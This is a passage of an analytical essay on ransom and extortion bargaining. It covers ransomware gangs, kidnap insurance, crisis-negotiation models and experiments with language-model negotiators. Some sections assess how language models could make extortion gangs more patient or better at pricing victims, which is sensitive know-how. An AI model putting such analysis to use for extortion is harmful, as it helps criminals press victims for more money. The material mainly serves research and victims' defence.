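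Strictly, the gang's option of selling the records should count the same way. It would then not affect the division, and the ransom would be about 552,000 instead of 567,000.

An equal split starting from the no-deal outcomes gave a price of 175,000 for the firm with the better backups, well below 300,000. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) explain when each approach is right by separating two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that the talks will collapse before either side chooses to leave. If the risk of collapse is the main pressure, the split starts from the no-deal outcomes and patience hardly matters. With a 5% chance of collapse after every refused offer and no other cost of delay, the original firm without backups would pay about 435,000.

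Extortion talks can collapse in many ways. Police may seize the gang's servers, a frightened hostage-taker may lose control, or a journalist may publish the story and remove the reason to pay for silence. These events do not hurt both sides equally. An arrest leaves a kidnapper much worse off than going unpaid, while the family may get the hostage back. If each extra day makes arrest more likely, the kidnapper has more reason to hurry, though the family may also fear what he will do when the police arrive.

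### What a language model changes about waiting

A negotiator's time costs money, and a language model can reduce that cost. The 246 negotiations in the Nord Security study contained over 11,500 messages, or about 47 each. If the gang writes half of them and each takes ten minutes, a case requires about four hours of work. Some of this work takes little skill. A ransomware negotiator told the podcast Malicious Life that victims usually deal first with a very junior gang member, who follows a script and has limits on what he can offer.

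Against a large company, saving four hours of cheap labour makes almost no difference to the gang's patience. Suppose the negotiator costs the gang 200 per round. That is less than 0.03% of a surplus of 750,000, but 4% of a surplus of 5,000. If we treat the 4% as a discount factor of 0.96 for the gang, and a small victim's discount factor is 0.90, the gang would get 74% of the surplus. If a language model raised the gang's discount factor to 0.99, its share would be 92%. Cheaper waiting should therefore have the most effect on small victims, with whom many gangs now don't bargain at all.

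A language model can also hold many conversations at once. A gang with forty open cases depends less on any one of them, so it can let a stubborn victim wait. An extortionist who is too busy to answer may lose people who would have paid. Holding more conversations increases the gang's income only if it can break into enough networks to find more victims.

Tiredness affects both sides. After a week of late-night messages, a manager may accept a bad price just to be finished. Software does not tire, so a firm that lets a language model handle the routine exchanges could keep its people rested for the decisions. However, the person who approves the payment is still under strain all week, and a lone hostage-taker still has to stay awake while a chatbot answers the police.

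Using a language model to negotiate does not restart a factory or make an arrest less likely. For a firm with encrypted systems, downtime usually costs much more than the negotiator's fee, so the firm may gain more patience by using AI to help its technicians restore the systems. A language model can remove much of an extortionist's impatience if it comes mainly from the cost of staff time, but not if he needs cash quickly or fears the police.

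### Language models with announced patience

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language models respond to discount factors. They ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer agent and a seller agent bargained over the quantity and price of a product. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. In the main experiment, each agent's prompt included both agents' discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

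In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds. Perfectly rational players, following the game's theoretical equilibrium, would have averaged 1.25. The agents achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before losses from delay were subtracted, but only 66.2% afterward, compared with 96.4% for rational players after the same subtraction.

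The three most capable models averaged 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the three weakest. In separate negotiations between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer as a seller than the smaller GPT-5-mini did, and earned $931 on average instead of $680. In 19.2% of the weakest models' negotiations, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, despite instructions not to. The rate was below 1% for the other models. In a ransom negotiation, the equivalent mistake would be to pay more than the firm's limit.

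Announced patience had a large effect on how the two sides divided the surplus, though a smaller one than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the buyer's 0.4, the buyer received 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted 13%. When the buyer had the same advantage, it received 71%, compared with a predicted 91%. The division was more equal than predicted for all nine models.

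Liang and Xu also measured how much of the variation in the buyer's share came from patience, the model's capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer. Together, these four features explained only about 15% of the variation. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion, or about 14% of the total.

That comparison left out which company made the model, but this also affected how buyers and sellers split the surplus. When both agents ran on the same model, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When the companies' best models faced one another, swapping the roles of buyer and seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Liang and Xu warn that such figures apply to particular versions and need to be measured again as the models change.

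### Real and prompted patience

Unlike a person who bargains for himself, a principal who uses a language model can prompt it to bargain as if delay cost him more or less than it does. A firm that loses 20,000 for each day of delay could instruct its agent to bargain as if it could wait all year.

Liang and Xu tested whether it helps to misstate a principal's patience to its agent. They set one agent's discount factor to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 in the prompt, where a higher factor means more patience, and kept the other agent at 0.9. They then valued the deals using the principal's real discount factor. When the real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it accurately. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt overstated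 it, while the results for buyers were mixed.

The number in the prompt clearly mattered, but no setting was best for every model and role. Liang and Xu ran 15 negotiations for each combination of conditions and picked the best setting after seeing the results, so the gains from choosing it are somewhat inflated.

The harm from holding out too long depends on how long each round takes. Two AI agents can exchange ten offers in a minute, so a few extra rounds add almost no downtime for the firm. If the gang's members read each message themselves and reply the next day, the same ten rounds take ten days, and the firm is down the whole time. An agent whose prompt gives only a discount factor cannot account for that difference.

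### When the other side does not believe it

These results are hard to apply to extortion, mainly because Liang and Xu told both agents the discount factors, and each agent could take the other's number as true. They did not test cases where one side's patience was hidden. Nobody in their experiment threatened harm either, so the buyer had no reason to suspect the seller of bluffing about its position.

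In a real case the firm sees only the gang's messages, not its prompt. Hack and Wu (2021) titled their article on the economics of ransomware negotiation *We wait, because we know you*. A gang could write those words just as easily if it urgently needed the money.

Binmore and colleagues discuss this problem in a version of the game where one side does not know how much its opponent loses by waiting. An opponent in a hurry may imitate a patient one to get the same terms. In some outcomes, an opponent in a hurry accepts the first offer, while a patient one refuses it and makes a counteroffer that favors itself more. The refusal is convincing because an opponent in a hurry would lose too much by waiting. In other outcomes, both kinds of opponent accept the same offer, so the first side does not learn which kind it faces.

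If waiting must be costly to prove anything, it is weaker evidence when a gang uses a cheap language model to negotiate. A gang that keeps a human negotiator on one case for two weeks shows that it can afford to pay him, but running a chatbot for that long shows very little about its staff or budget. The gang's silence is still some evidence that it does not need the money this week, although the firm may be unable to tell patience from stubbornness.

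The firm also has reason to hide how fast its losses are growing, but it may have less success than the gang. A gang that has copied the firm's files can read its accounts and estimate what each idle day costs, while the firm seldom knows who is in the gang or how soon they need to be paid.

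## Information: knowing what the target can pay

A gang that has read a firm's accounts still does not know the firm's reservation value, which is the most it would pay. That also depends on how soon the firm's technicians can restore its systems, how much the stolen records would embarrass it and how much it trusts the gang. An extortionist who cannot tell which targets would pay a lot has to ask too much of some or too little of others.

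### One demand, two kinds of target

Suppose half of a gang's targets would pay up to 200,000 and the other half up to 800,000. Call the first group poor and the second rich, though a wealthy firm with good backups may count as poor. The gang can sell any target's records for 50,000, so it won't accept less than that from the target. It makes one demand of each target, which then pays or refuses.

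If the gang cannot tell the two kinds of target apart, it has to choose one price for everybody. At 200,000 all of them pay, and the gang gains 150,000 more per target than it would by selling the records. At 800,000 only the rich pay, but the gang gains 750,000 from each of them, so its average gain per target is 375,000. The gang therefore asks for 800,000. Half the talks break down, although the poor targets and the gang would both have preferred a deal at, say, 150,000.

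If the gang knew every target's limit, it would ask each one for exactly that much. Every target would pay, and the gang would gain 450,000 on average. Economists call this *price discrimination*, which means charging buyers different prices for the same thing based on what each is willing to pay.

In practice, a gang can at best roughly estimate what a target can pay. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of targets as rich or poor. Of the targets it labels rich, nine in ten pay 800,000, for an average gain of 675,000 across that group. The targets it labels poor all pay 200,000, for a gain of 150,000 each. Overall, the gang gains an average of 412,500 per target, and 95% of targets pay.

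| Share of targets the gang labels correctly | Average gain per target | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 375,000 | 50% |
| 80% | 375,000 | 50% or 90% |
| 90% | 412,500 | 95% |
| 100% | 450,000 | 100% |

An estimate that is right 80% of the time or less does not increase the gang's income. At 80%, one in five targets labelled poor is actually rich, so demanding 800,000 from that group nets an average of 150,000, the same as demanding 200,000. With a less accurate estimate, the gang earns more by ignoring the labels and asking everyone for 800,000. A language model that improved the gang's guesses from 60% to 75% right would therefore not raise its income. If the gang wrongly trusted a model that was right only 60% of the time, it would net just 300,000 per target, though 80% of targets would pay.

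The result also depends on how many targets are rich. If only one in ten would pay 800,000, a gang that can't tell which ones are rich asks everyone for 200,000, and they all pay. With an estimate that is right 90% of the time, the gang gains more by demanding 800,000 from the targets labelled rich, even though only half of them are. Its average gain rises from 150,000 to 190,500, but 9% of talks now fail, up from none. Better information therefore makes failed talks rarer if the gang would otherwise have asked for too much, but can make them more common if it would have asked for too little.

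### Finding out by bargaining

Most gangs that negotiate make more than one demand. A gang can start high and lower its price, so that the targets with the most to lose pay early and the others wait for a discount. But rich targets can wait too. Suppose they know that the gang will cut its price to 200,000 after a week, and that a deal next week is worth 90% as much to them as a deal today. A rich target would gain 600,000 from the lower price, which is worth 540,000 now, so it pays today only if the price is 260,000 or less. The gang then gains at most 180,000 per target on average, less than half of what it would gain if it could credibly refuse to bargain.

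An extorter can learn what a target can pay from how long it is willing to wait, provided that delay hurts a rich target more than a poor one. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) provides the best evidence of this. It studied thousands of captives whom Barbary pirates released for ransom between 1575 and 1692. Longer delays led to lower ransoms, largely because the pirates took a buyer's willingness to wait as a sign of a low limit on what the buyer would pay. The paper used differences in delay that plausibly had nothing to do with a captive's value, so its result is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations in ransomware data.

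In a 2016 draft, Ambrus and colleagues reported that a model in which the seller sorts buyers in this way fitted both the prices and how often buyers accepted. In a 2011 version, they used a different model and estimated that the bargaining was very efficient even though buyers knew things the pirate sellers did not, which suggests that private information need not ruin many deals.

Some gangs instead offer a menu of services or a fixed price list. In the leaked negotiations that eSecurity Planet described, 21.6% of attackers offered a decryption tool on its own and 16.7% sold the destruction of data as an extra. A firm that asks only for deletion reveals that it can probably restore its files. Hack and Wu reproduce a price list from a Chinese group that charged $3,000 per computer for fewer than ten computers and $260 per computer for 5,000 or more. This let the group charge larger victims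 more without studying their finances.

### How much do gangs know?

Hack and Wu believe that gangs know how much a victim will pay before the talks begin. Their main dataset covers 681 negotiations from 2019, in which 116 victims paid an average of about $400,000. Hack and Wu knew the annual revenue of 32 of these payers. Among them, firms with at least $100 million in revenue paid more in total than smaller firms but a smaller share of their revenue, with a median of 0.22% compared with about 1.1%.

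The figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Three firms with revenues of about $7 million paid roughly $67,000, $87,000 and $369,000. If the gang knew what each would pay, firms with similar revenues must have had very different limits. The sample also leaves out the 83% of victims who paid nothing, including those who found the price too high. Even a gang that guessed badly would therefore be left with payers whose ransoms seemed to suit their means.

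Some of the chats also suggest that gangs know less than they claim. One gang told a victim that it used "mathematical algorithms" to set each price according to the client's finances, but it opened at $13 million and settled for $500,000. Another demanded $28.75 million from a Fortune 500 company and justified the sum mainly by the number of servers it had encrypted and the labour needed to restore them. The company paid $14.4 million. Hack and Wu suspect that people who can break into networks often cannot make sense of complicated financial accounts. A language model could do this for them, and some gangs already use one to read stolen files.

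More recent demands do follow the victim's size. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had suffered an attack in the previous year. Among those with encrypted data, the median demand was $140,000 for organisations with revenue below $50 million and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Sophos infers that attackers research their victims, but a gang could produce much the same pattern by looking up revenue online or charging by the server. The demands also did not rise steadily with revenue. Organisations with revenue of $250 million to $500 million faced a median demand of $1.37 million, more than twice the figure for the next revenue band up.

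Intel 471's *Ransomware negotiations* puts typical demands at 1% to 5% of revenue, though some small firms face more. When the threat is to publish data, revenue is a poor guide to a victim's limit, because the limit depends heavily on what the files contain. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) compares two gangs that steal data without encrypting it. Payments linked to ShinyHunters have averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. Clop named about 71 victims of its latest campaign, but the security company GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. Clop had taken mostly engineering files, which create less legal pressure than customers' personal data.

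### Who ends up paying

Meurs and colleagues report that victims are more likely to pay after a high opening demand and a discount than after a low fixed demand. They call this a pricing paradox and explain it by selection. Attackers mostly negotiate with victims who seem able to pay a lot. Victims who can restore their files tend not to engage, and others leave when the attacker refuses to lower the price. Those who remain are the most willing to pay, so the high opening demand may not be the reason they paid.

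Their chat data support this reading. Among the 237 published chats, victims who faced larger opening demands were less likely to pay, once the researchers accounted for the number of messages and the size of the discount. In the 481 police and incident-response cases, the opening demand had no statistically significant effect on payment.

For those cases, Meurs and colleagues ran a separate statistical analysis of each step, from the attacker's decision to negotiate to the payment. Attackers who had copied data were more likely to negotiate but gave smaller discounts. Victims with higher revenue were more likely to enter talks and got smaller discounts. The regression table shows no significant effect of revenue on whether a victim was offered a discount (p = 0.116), although Meurs and colleagues write that victims with higher revenue were more likely to be offered one.

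Insurance was also associated with smaller discounts, but not with a higher chance of payment, possibly because many policies also cover income lost while systems are down, which makes refusing cheaper for the victim as well as paying. Hack and Wu quote a chat in which a gang that had learned of a victim's policy refused to go below the insured sum, which is consistent with the smaller discounts.

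Gangs that refuse to lower their prices may get paid less often. LockBit 3.0 gave an average discount of 7.7%, and 3 of its 45 victims paid. Akira, Conti and REvil gave average discounts of 22% to 41%, and about a third of their victims paid. As in the example, a gang that will not lower its price should lose payments from poor targets. But these gangs attacked different victims, and the data include only chats that became public.

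All these findings are correlations, and the police and incident-response cases end in January 2023. Meurs and colleagues also could not measure what each attacker knew about the victim, so they could not test directly whether better information raises ransoms.

### What victims pay in 2026

About one victim in five now pays, judging by the cases of firms that help victims respond. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment. Coveware's payment rate for the same quarter of 2025 was similar, at 23%, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Hinton also reports a similar rate for GuidePoint, where about six of only 29 negotiations ended in payment.

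Other sources count different victims. Sophos gives a payment rate only for organisations whose data the attackers encrypted, which excludes failed attacks and attacks that only stole data. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found about $820 million in payments for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives the median payment from the same data.

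| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | Median $400,000, average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | Its own negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Sophos | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data, early 2026 | 48% | Median $769,000 |
| Chainalysis, in TechRadar | Victims worldwide, 2025 | 28% | Median $59,556 |

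A few large payments can raise the average far above the median. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports an average payment of $1,880,612 and a median of $150,000 for the second quarter of 2026. Much of the gap came from law firms that paid a gang called Silent Ransom to keep legal records private.

Estimates also differ on how far victims bargain the price down. Among the 507 organisations that told Sophos both what was demanded and what they paid, the median payment was 90% of the demand. About half paid less than the demand, 30% paid it in full and 18% paid more. The median discount in the leaked chats was much larger, at 57%, perhaps because the gangs and victims in long chats are the ones willing to bargain.

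Many of the 80% of targets who do not pay probably did not value what the gang was selling at even the lowest price it would accept, so the gang could not make them pay by learning more about their finances.

### How kidnap insurers manage information

In kidnapping for ransom, the targets' side is organised to learn more than the kidnappers. Around 20 insurers compete to sell kidnapping insurance at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. Their staff work on the same floor and discuss cases without letting details reach kidnappers, according to The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance*. Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* reports that when an insured person is kidnapped, the family or employer gets an experienced consultant, who first finds out whether the caller is holding a living hostage.

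The insurers also try to stop one settlement from raising the price of the next. A hostage's family has little reason to consider later victims, but an insurer has many clients who could be among them. If a family quickly offers a large sum, other kidnappers hear about it and conclude they can ask for more. Good Authority gives the example of Somalia, where a few unusually high ransoms set off a boom in piracy. The economist Anja Shortland recalls in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* that Somali pirates and shipowners often negotiated for months and occasionally years.

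These arrangements seem to keep most ransoms low. Most kidnappings end with ransoms of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to a paper by Shortland quoted in Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016). In The Fence's *Kidnap for ransom*, a former underwriter gives a higher average, which rose from £205,000 to £292,000 during the writer's career. Both accounts can be right if a few very large ransoms pull up the average. The underwriter's own cases ranged from £20 for a busload of people to £870,000 each for two hostages.

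Shortland's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that participants in a workshop on kidnapping and ransomware agreed that the methods used to negotiate kidnappings would not serve as a model for ransomware. One difference is that a family can see whether the hostage comes home.

### What a target can hide and what it can check

Hack and Wu advise victims to convince the gang that they cannot afford the price, but the results in their examples differ greatly. One firm cited a difficult year and got $50,000 off a demand of $2 million. Another raised its offer in small steps, long after the first deadline, and paid $1.5 million instead of $12 million.

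Any firm can plead that it is short of money. A language model can help rich and poor firms alike make that plea more convincing, so gangs have less reason to believe it. The plea also fails if the gang has a document that contradicts it, so Hack and Wu recommend keeping insurance policies off any server an intruder could reach.

The target can also test the gang's claims. In one chat that Meurs and colleagues quote, the Akira gang opened by announcing a list of the data it had taken, then admitted that it had taken none. The opening was probably a standard text. Trend Micro found that gangs usually offer to decrypt a few sample files. Gangs sometimes also provide a list of what they stole. A sample shows that the gang has a working key or some of the data, but not how much else it has.

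Extortionists once benefited when victims were unsure what had been stolen. In 2021, when Clop first stole data from many companies at once, victims had little confidence that they could find out, and Coveware estimates that close to 25% of them paid. By the second quarter of 2026, the payment rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15%. Better checks of what was stolen explain only part of the drop, because firms have also learned that paying rarely frees them from the duty to notify customers and regulators.

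Experienced negotiators can tell a victim which threats the gang is likely to carry out. Gangs often threaten to double the ransom if the victim doesn't pay within 48 hours, but Meurs and colleagues write that they rarely enforce this. Past cases also show that an attacker may demand more after being paid. One firm in Meurs and colleagues' data paid €10,000, and the attacker then claimed that this was the price per server and demanded about €1.3 million. The firm refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery. Victims who faced such extra demands almost always lacked usable backups, and the attacker had learned from the first payment how badly they needed the key.

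Shortland told Marketplace (2019) that kidnappers keep their promises only because they want to do business again, so someone has to record who kept them. Such a record works for promises to release hostages or hand over decryption keys, but much less well for promises to delete data. Many advisers recommended paying LockBit because they assumed it would protect its reputation. When police took down the gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete.

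Two cases from 2026 suggest that paying an extortionist doesn't guarantee secrecy. In June a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but according to Coveware a separate criminal group still had samples and the victims' names. Later that year, leaked chats from Silent Ransom named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

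Each such case gives firms another reason to offer less, even to a gang that knows their finances perfectly. A language model can help a firm search past cases for a gang's broken promises, but neither side can use one to prove that no copy of the data remains.

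## Talk: what crisis negotiation and AI tournaments say about rapport and pressure

In Rubinstein's model, bargainers only exchange offers, but real bargainers also threaten, plead, explain themselves and lose their tempers. In the standard theory, this talk matters only if it changes what the other side believes about limits, patience or commitment. Police negotiators, however, think that a person in crisis often cannot weigh an offer until somebody has calmed him down, so talking has to come before bargaining.

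### What police negotiators do

*Assessment of Hostage Situations and Their Perpetrators* (Ireland, 2017) traces the method to the New York Police Department, which introduced it in the 1970s after the killing of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics and the deaths of prisoners and hostages in the Attica prison riot.

A negotiator first tries to slow the incident down. According to *Hostage negotiator resilience*, this gives the person time to vent and to reconsider something he may have done on impulse, and it gives the police time to learn who he is and what he wants. Delay works here by letting emotions cool, whereas in the ransom examples it worked by hurting one side more than the other.

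The negotiator has no power to grant the important demands. Dolnik (2003) writes in *Contrasting Dynamics of Crisis Negotiations* that the same person should never both negotiate and command the operation, because a negotiator needs to be able to refer demands to a superior. This helps the police gain time, whereas Schelling's board of directors limited its agent's powers in order to hold a price. A second negotiator takes notes, gives advice and watches how the first is coping. A language model could do some of this work without addressing the hostage-taker.

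### The stairway model

The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit set out the order of work in its Behavioral Change Stairway Model. Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, describe five stages, each of which builds on the ones before it:

1. Active listening: the negotiator asks open questions, paraphrases the answers, names the emotions he hears and leaves pauses.
2. Empathy: he comes to understand how the situation looks to the other person, and shows that he does.
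3. Rapport: the person begins to trust him.
4. Influence: the person becomes willing to consider his suggestions.
5. Behavioural change: the person comes out, releases a hostage or puts down the weapon.

The crisis negotiator Simon Wells notes that trainers at the FBI and in Britain use the staircase to explain the phases of a negotiation.

Grubb (2023) explains in *Effective Police Negotiation* that much of this comes from psychotherapy. She cites laboratory research in which anxious people took longer to check a logical inference, scanned their options haphazardly and chose one without considering the rest. This is a reason to calm people before reasoning with them. She also cites a review of 24 studies of therapy, which found a correlation of 0.26 between the quality of the relationship and the result of the treatment. That accounts for only about 7% of the differences in results, and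 most people in therapy are in a very different situation from someone barricaded in a house.

It is unclear whether the stages must come in order. Vecchi and colleagues say they must, while Ireland describes a later version of the model in which a negotiator may skip steps. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a rare experiment on the question in *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models*. Researchers at the University of Twente asked people to imagine standing on a bridge and considering suicide, then sent them text messages from a negotiator. When the messages tried to build empathy, rapport and trust before asking the person to move to safety, 55% agreed, compared with 32% when the request came first.

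Both groups ended with medium to high rapport and trust, so asking too early did not seem to harm the relationship. In a separate survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries, 78% said they had sometimes reached influence early in real cases by skipping a stage. The experiment supports the usual order on average, but its participants were in no danger and were mostly Dutch or German. It also varied only the timing of the negotiator's request and did not compare the stairway with a very different way of talking.

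### How good is an 80% success rate?

Dolnik cites an FBI database in which about 80% of hostage and barricade incidents ended with no injury to hostages or perpetrators. Ireland puts the success rate of crisis negotiation at 80% to 95%.

Neither figure has a control group. Police cannot leave a random half of sieges without a negotiator, so nobody knows how many would have ended peacefully if officers had just surrounded the building and waited. If that share were 70%, negotiators would account for only 10 of the 80 percentage points.

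Ireland contrasts negotiation with armed assaults, which result in injury or death 78% of the time. This contrast cannot show how much harm negotiation prevents, because assaults probably happen in the more dangerous cases. The police are more likely to storm a building after talks have failed or a killing has begun.

The databases also contain few people who resemble an extortionist. Grubb cites an American count in which 90% of incidents involved no hostage. In Scotland between 2005 and 2008, 59% of the incidents that negotiators attended involved a threat of self-harm, and in English data 51% of cases involved a suicide threat. Dolnik thinks the success rate is so high mainly because few of these incidents are planned. Someone who took a hostage on impulse is more likely to regret it as the hours pass.

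Grubb concludes that nobody has yet validated a model of effective negotiation, and that the field still relies heavily on anecdote and observation. She calls for more research using recordings of real cases.

### What the transcripts show

Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, studied transcripts of such recordings from nine American hostage incidents, four of which negotiators resolved peacefully. *Linguistic style matching* is the degree to which two people use the same kinds of words at the same rates. To measure it, Taylor and Thomas divided each transcript into six equal parts, then used a word-counting program to find how often each speaker used 18 kinds of words, such as articles, negations and words for positive emotion.

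The average correlation between the negotiator's and the hostage-taker's word use was 0.46 in the successful negotiations and 0.05 in the unsuccessful ones, where matching also varied much more from one part of the conversation to the next. Taylor and Thomas had expected two further differences that did not clearly appear. Matching from one turn to the next was almost the same in both groups, at 0.05 and 0.04, and it did not reliably rise towards the end of successful talks.

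The successful and failed negotiations did differ in what the speakers matched from turn to turn. In the successful cases, both sides tended to express positive emotion and talk about the present. In the failures, they matched each other's negations and references to the past. The police more often set the style in the successful cases, and the hostage-takers more often did in the failures.

These results are weaker than the gap between 0.46 and 0.05 suggests. The study covers only nine incidents, chosen because their transcripts were available. Its main significance test compares the two groups across 18 word categories and treats each category as independent evidence, although all 18 come from the same nine conversations. A hostage-taker who has already decided to surrender may also start to talk like the negotiator, so the similarity in language could be a result of that decision rather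 than a cause.

Taylor and Thomas suggested that software could track matching during a live incident. A language model would now make this easy, but the negotiator could not tell from a falling score whether the words were causing the problem or only reflecting it.

The psychologist Ellen Giebels interviewed European negotiators about how they influence people and drew up a list of ten tactics, which researchers later checked against recorded incidents in the Netherlands and Belgium. The list includes pressure as well as warmth. Some tactics depend on the relationship, such as being kind or stressing what the two sides have in common. Others depend on the content of the message, such as logical argument, trading concessions or warning of consequences. Grubb suggests that intimidation may help in some hostage-takings but is less suitable for someone in a personal crisis. The list does not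 show how well each tactic works.

People can also respond differently to the same tactic. *Interaction patterns in crisis negotiations* (Giebels and Taylor, 2009) examined 25 incidents and compared perpetrators from "low-context" cultures, such as those of northern Europe and the United States, with those from "high-context" cultures, such as those of China and Russia. People in low-context cultures tend to state their meaning explicitly, while people in high-context cultures leave more of it to the situation. The low-context perpetrators used more reasoned arguments and were more likely to respond to such arguments with a compromise. They also made more threats, but the high-context perpetrators were more likely to respond to a threat with a threat of their own. A gang and its victim often come from different countries, so a single style may not suit everyone the model negotiates with.

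### Emotional and instrumental hostage-taking

Ireland distinguishes *expressive* hostage-taking, which is mainly an outburst of emotion, from *instrumental* hostage-taking, which is a means to an end. A man who holds his own child hostage may say that he wants more visits. If he is really distressed that his former partner makes every decision without him, offering more visits may make things worse, because it shows him that nobody is listening. A robber who grabs a bank clerk and demands that the police let him leave really does want to escape. Most cases lie between the two, and one person can have both kinds of motive.

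Donohue, Ramesh and Borchgrevink (1991), in *Crisis Bargaining*, studied nine hostage negotiations and found that their course varied with the hostage-taker's purpose. Hostage-takers whom police had caught committing a crime were competitive at first and then became more cooperative. Mentally ill hostage-takers were cooperative at first and then became more competitive, while those in domestic disputes remained competitive throughout. The study averaged only three cases per type, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

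The trapped criminals are the most like extortionists, but their softening can be explained without rapport. With armed police outside, a robber's chances of escape usually get worse by the hour, so he may cooperate whatever he thinks of the negotiator.

Instrumental hostage-takers can also have reason to sound desperate. Dolnik cites an analysis of terrorist sieges that found the hostage-takers wanted to die in only 1% of cases, while in 94% they were willing to die but preferred not to. By announcing that they are ready to die, they weaken the government's threat to storm the building. A negotiator who treated the announcement purely as distress would miss its use as a bargaining tactic.

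### What carries over to extortion for money

The FBI has a list of eight conditions that make a hostage incident negotiable. Dolnik judges that most kidnappings fail five of them. Ransomware clearly fails at least four of these five:

- The police must be able to threaten force, but in a ransomware case no police surround the gang.
- The hostage-taker must see the negotiator as someone who can hurt him but wants to help, and the firm usually can't hurt the gang.
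- The police must have contained the location, but nobody may know where the gang is.
- The negotiator must be able to deal with whoever makes the decisions, and the person typing may be a junior with a script.

Dolnik adds that negotiation nevertheless resolves most kidnappings. But a kidnapping for ransom normally ends well because the kidnapper gets money, whereas a siege ends well when the hostage-taker gives up, often with little to show for it. The 80% success rate for sieges is therefore almost useless for estimating the chance of talking an extortionist out of his demand.

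Some police negotiating habits should still help a target. Careful listening can reveal what the extortionist knows and how urgently he wants to settle. A negotiator who can't approve payment has a natural reason to ask for time. Kidnap consultants go further and usually don't speak to the kidnappers directly. According to Dolnik, they advise a "voice", who knows the local language and culture and is not too close to the victim's family. A model that advises a human negotiator would have a role similar to the consultant's.

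The stairway's central claim, that a good relationship leads to a change of behaviour, is the least likely to carry over. A gang member who likes the firm's negotiator still has a boss, a share of the proceeds and other victims to think about. Rapport might get the firm another day or a discount he is allowed to give. In a ransomware case, a manager who has not slept since the attack is more likely to be close to an emotional crisis than the gang member is, so calming techniques may do more good within the target's own team than in the chat with the gang.

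### How gangs and victims write

*Preliminary Insights in the Language of Extortion in Ransomware Dialogues* (Cerutti, Giacomin and colleagues, 2026) examines published ransomware chats involving 24 gangs. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to give each message two labels, which people then reviewed. One label recorded what the sender was doing, such as giving an instruction, making a commitment or commenting on an offer. The other recorded how the sender was trying to persuade, for example by stating facts, appealing to fairness or adding urgency. The researchers divided each chat into twenty equal stretches so they could compare chats of different lengths.

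Most chats followed a similar course. They opened with instructions, statements about the attack and messages that kept the exchange going, along with some early pressure to act. Comments on offers then became more common and dominated the middle of the conversation. Appeals to fairness were the most frequent argument over roughly the same period, with victims pleading hardship and gangs presenting their prices as reasonable. Towards the end, the messages returned to facts and procedure, such as confirming a payment.

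This looks more like a tense commercial dispute than a siege. Cerutti and colleagues write that attackers' language projects control and simulates professionalism. If gangs already follow stable routines, a language model could easily write such messages, but it would add little beyond a template. It might help more in the middle of the chat, where each side has to answer the other's specific arguments.

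The researchers did not test whether any kind of argument lowers the ransom, and they leave that question for later work. Their charts of how chats develop combine both sides' messages, so a rise in fairness appeals could come from victims, gangs or both. They plan to compare labels from several models but have not yet done so, which makes it hard to tell how reliable GPT-4o's labels were. Some gangs appear in very few chats. Cloak, for example, seemed to issue only instructions, but that may be because so little of its writing is public.

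### A tournament of prompted negotiators

Police researchers have studied small sets of transcripts, nine in one study and 25 in another, but with language models, researchers can run thousands of negotiations. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people wrote prompts for AI negotiators. Every agent then faced every other agent, for a total of more than 180,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the two sides bargained only over the price of a chair. The others, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues that the sides could trade against each other.

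The researchers used another model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an effort to understand the other side) and dominance (assertiveness). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often and left a better impression on their counterparts. In the lease and job scenarios, they also earned more points overall. When talks ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. Longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

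These results suggest a trade-off. Suppose the firm in the worked example must choose between a hard and a warm agent, with a surplus of 750,000 to divide. The deal rates and ransoms here are invented:

| Firm's agent | Talks that end in a deal | Ransom | Firm's average gain | Gang's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 350,000 | 270,000 | 180,000 |
| Warm | 80% | 425,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

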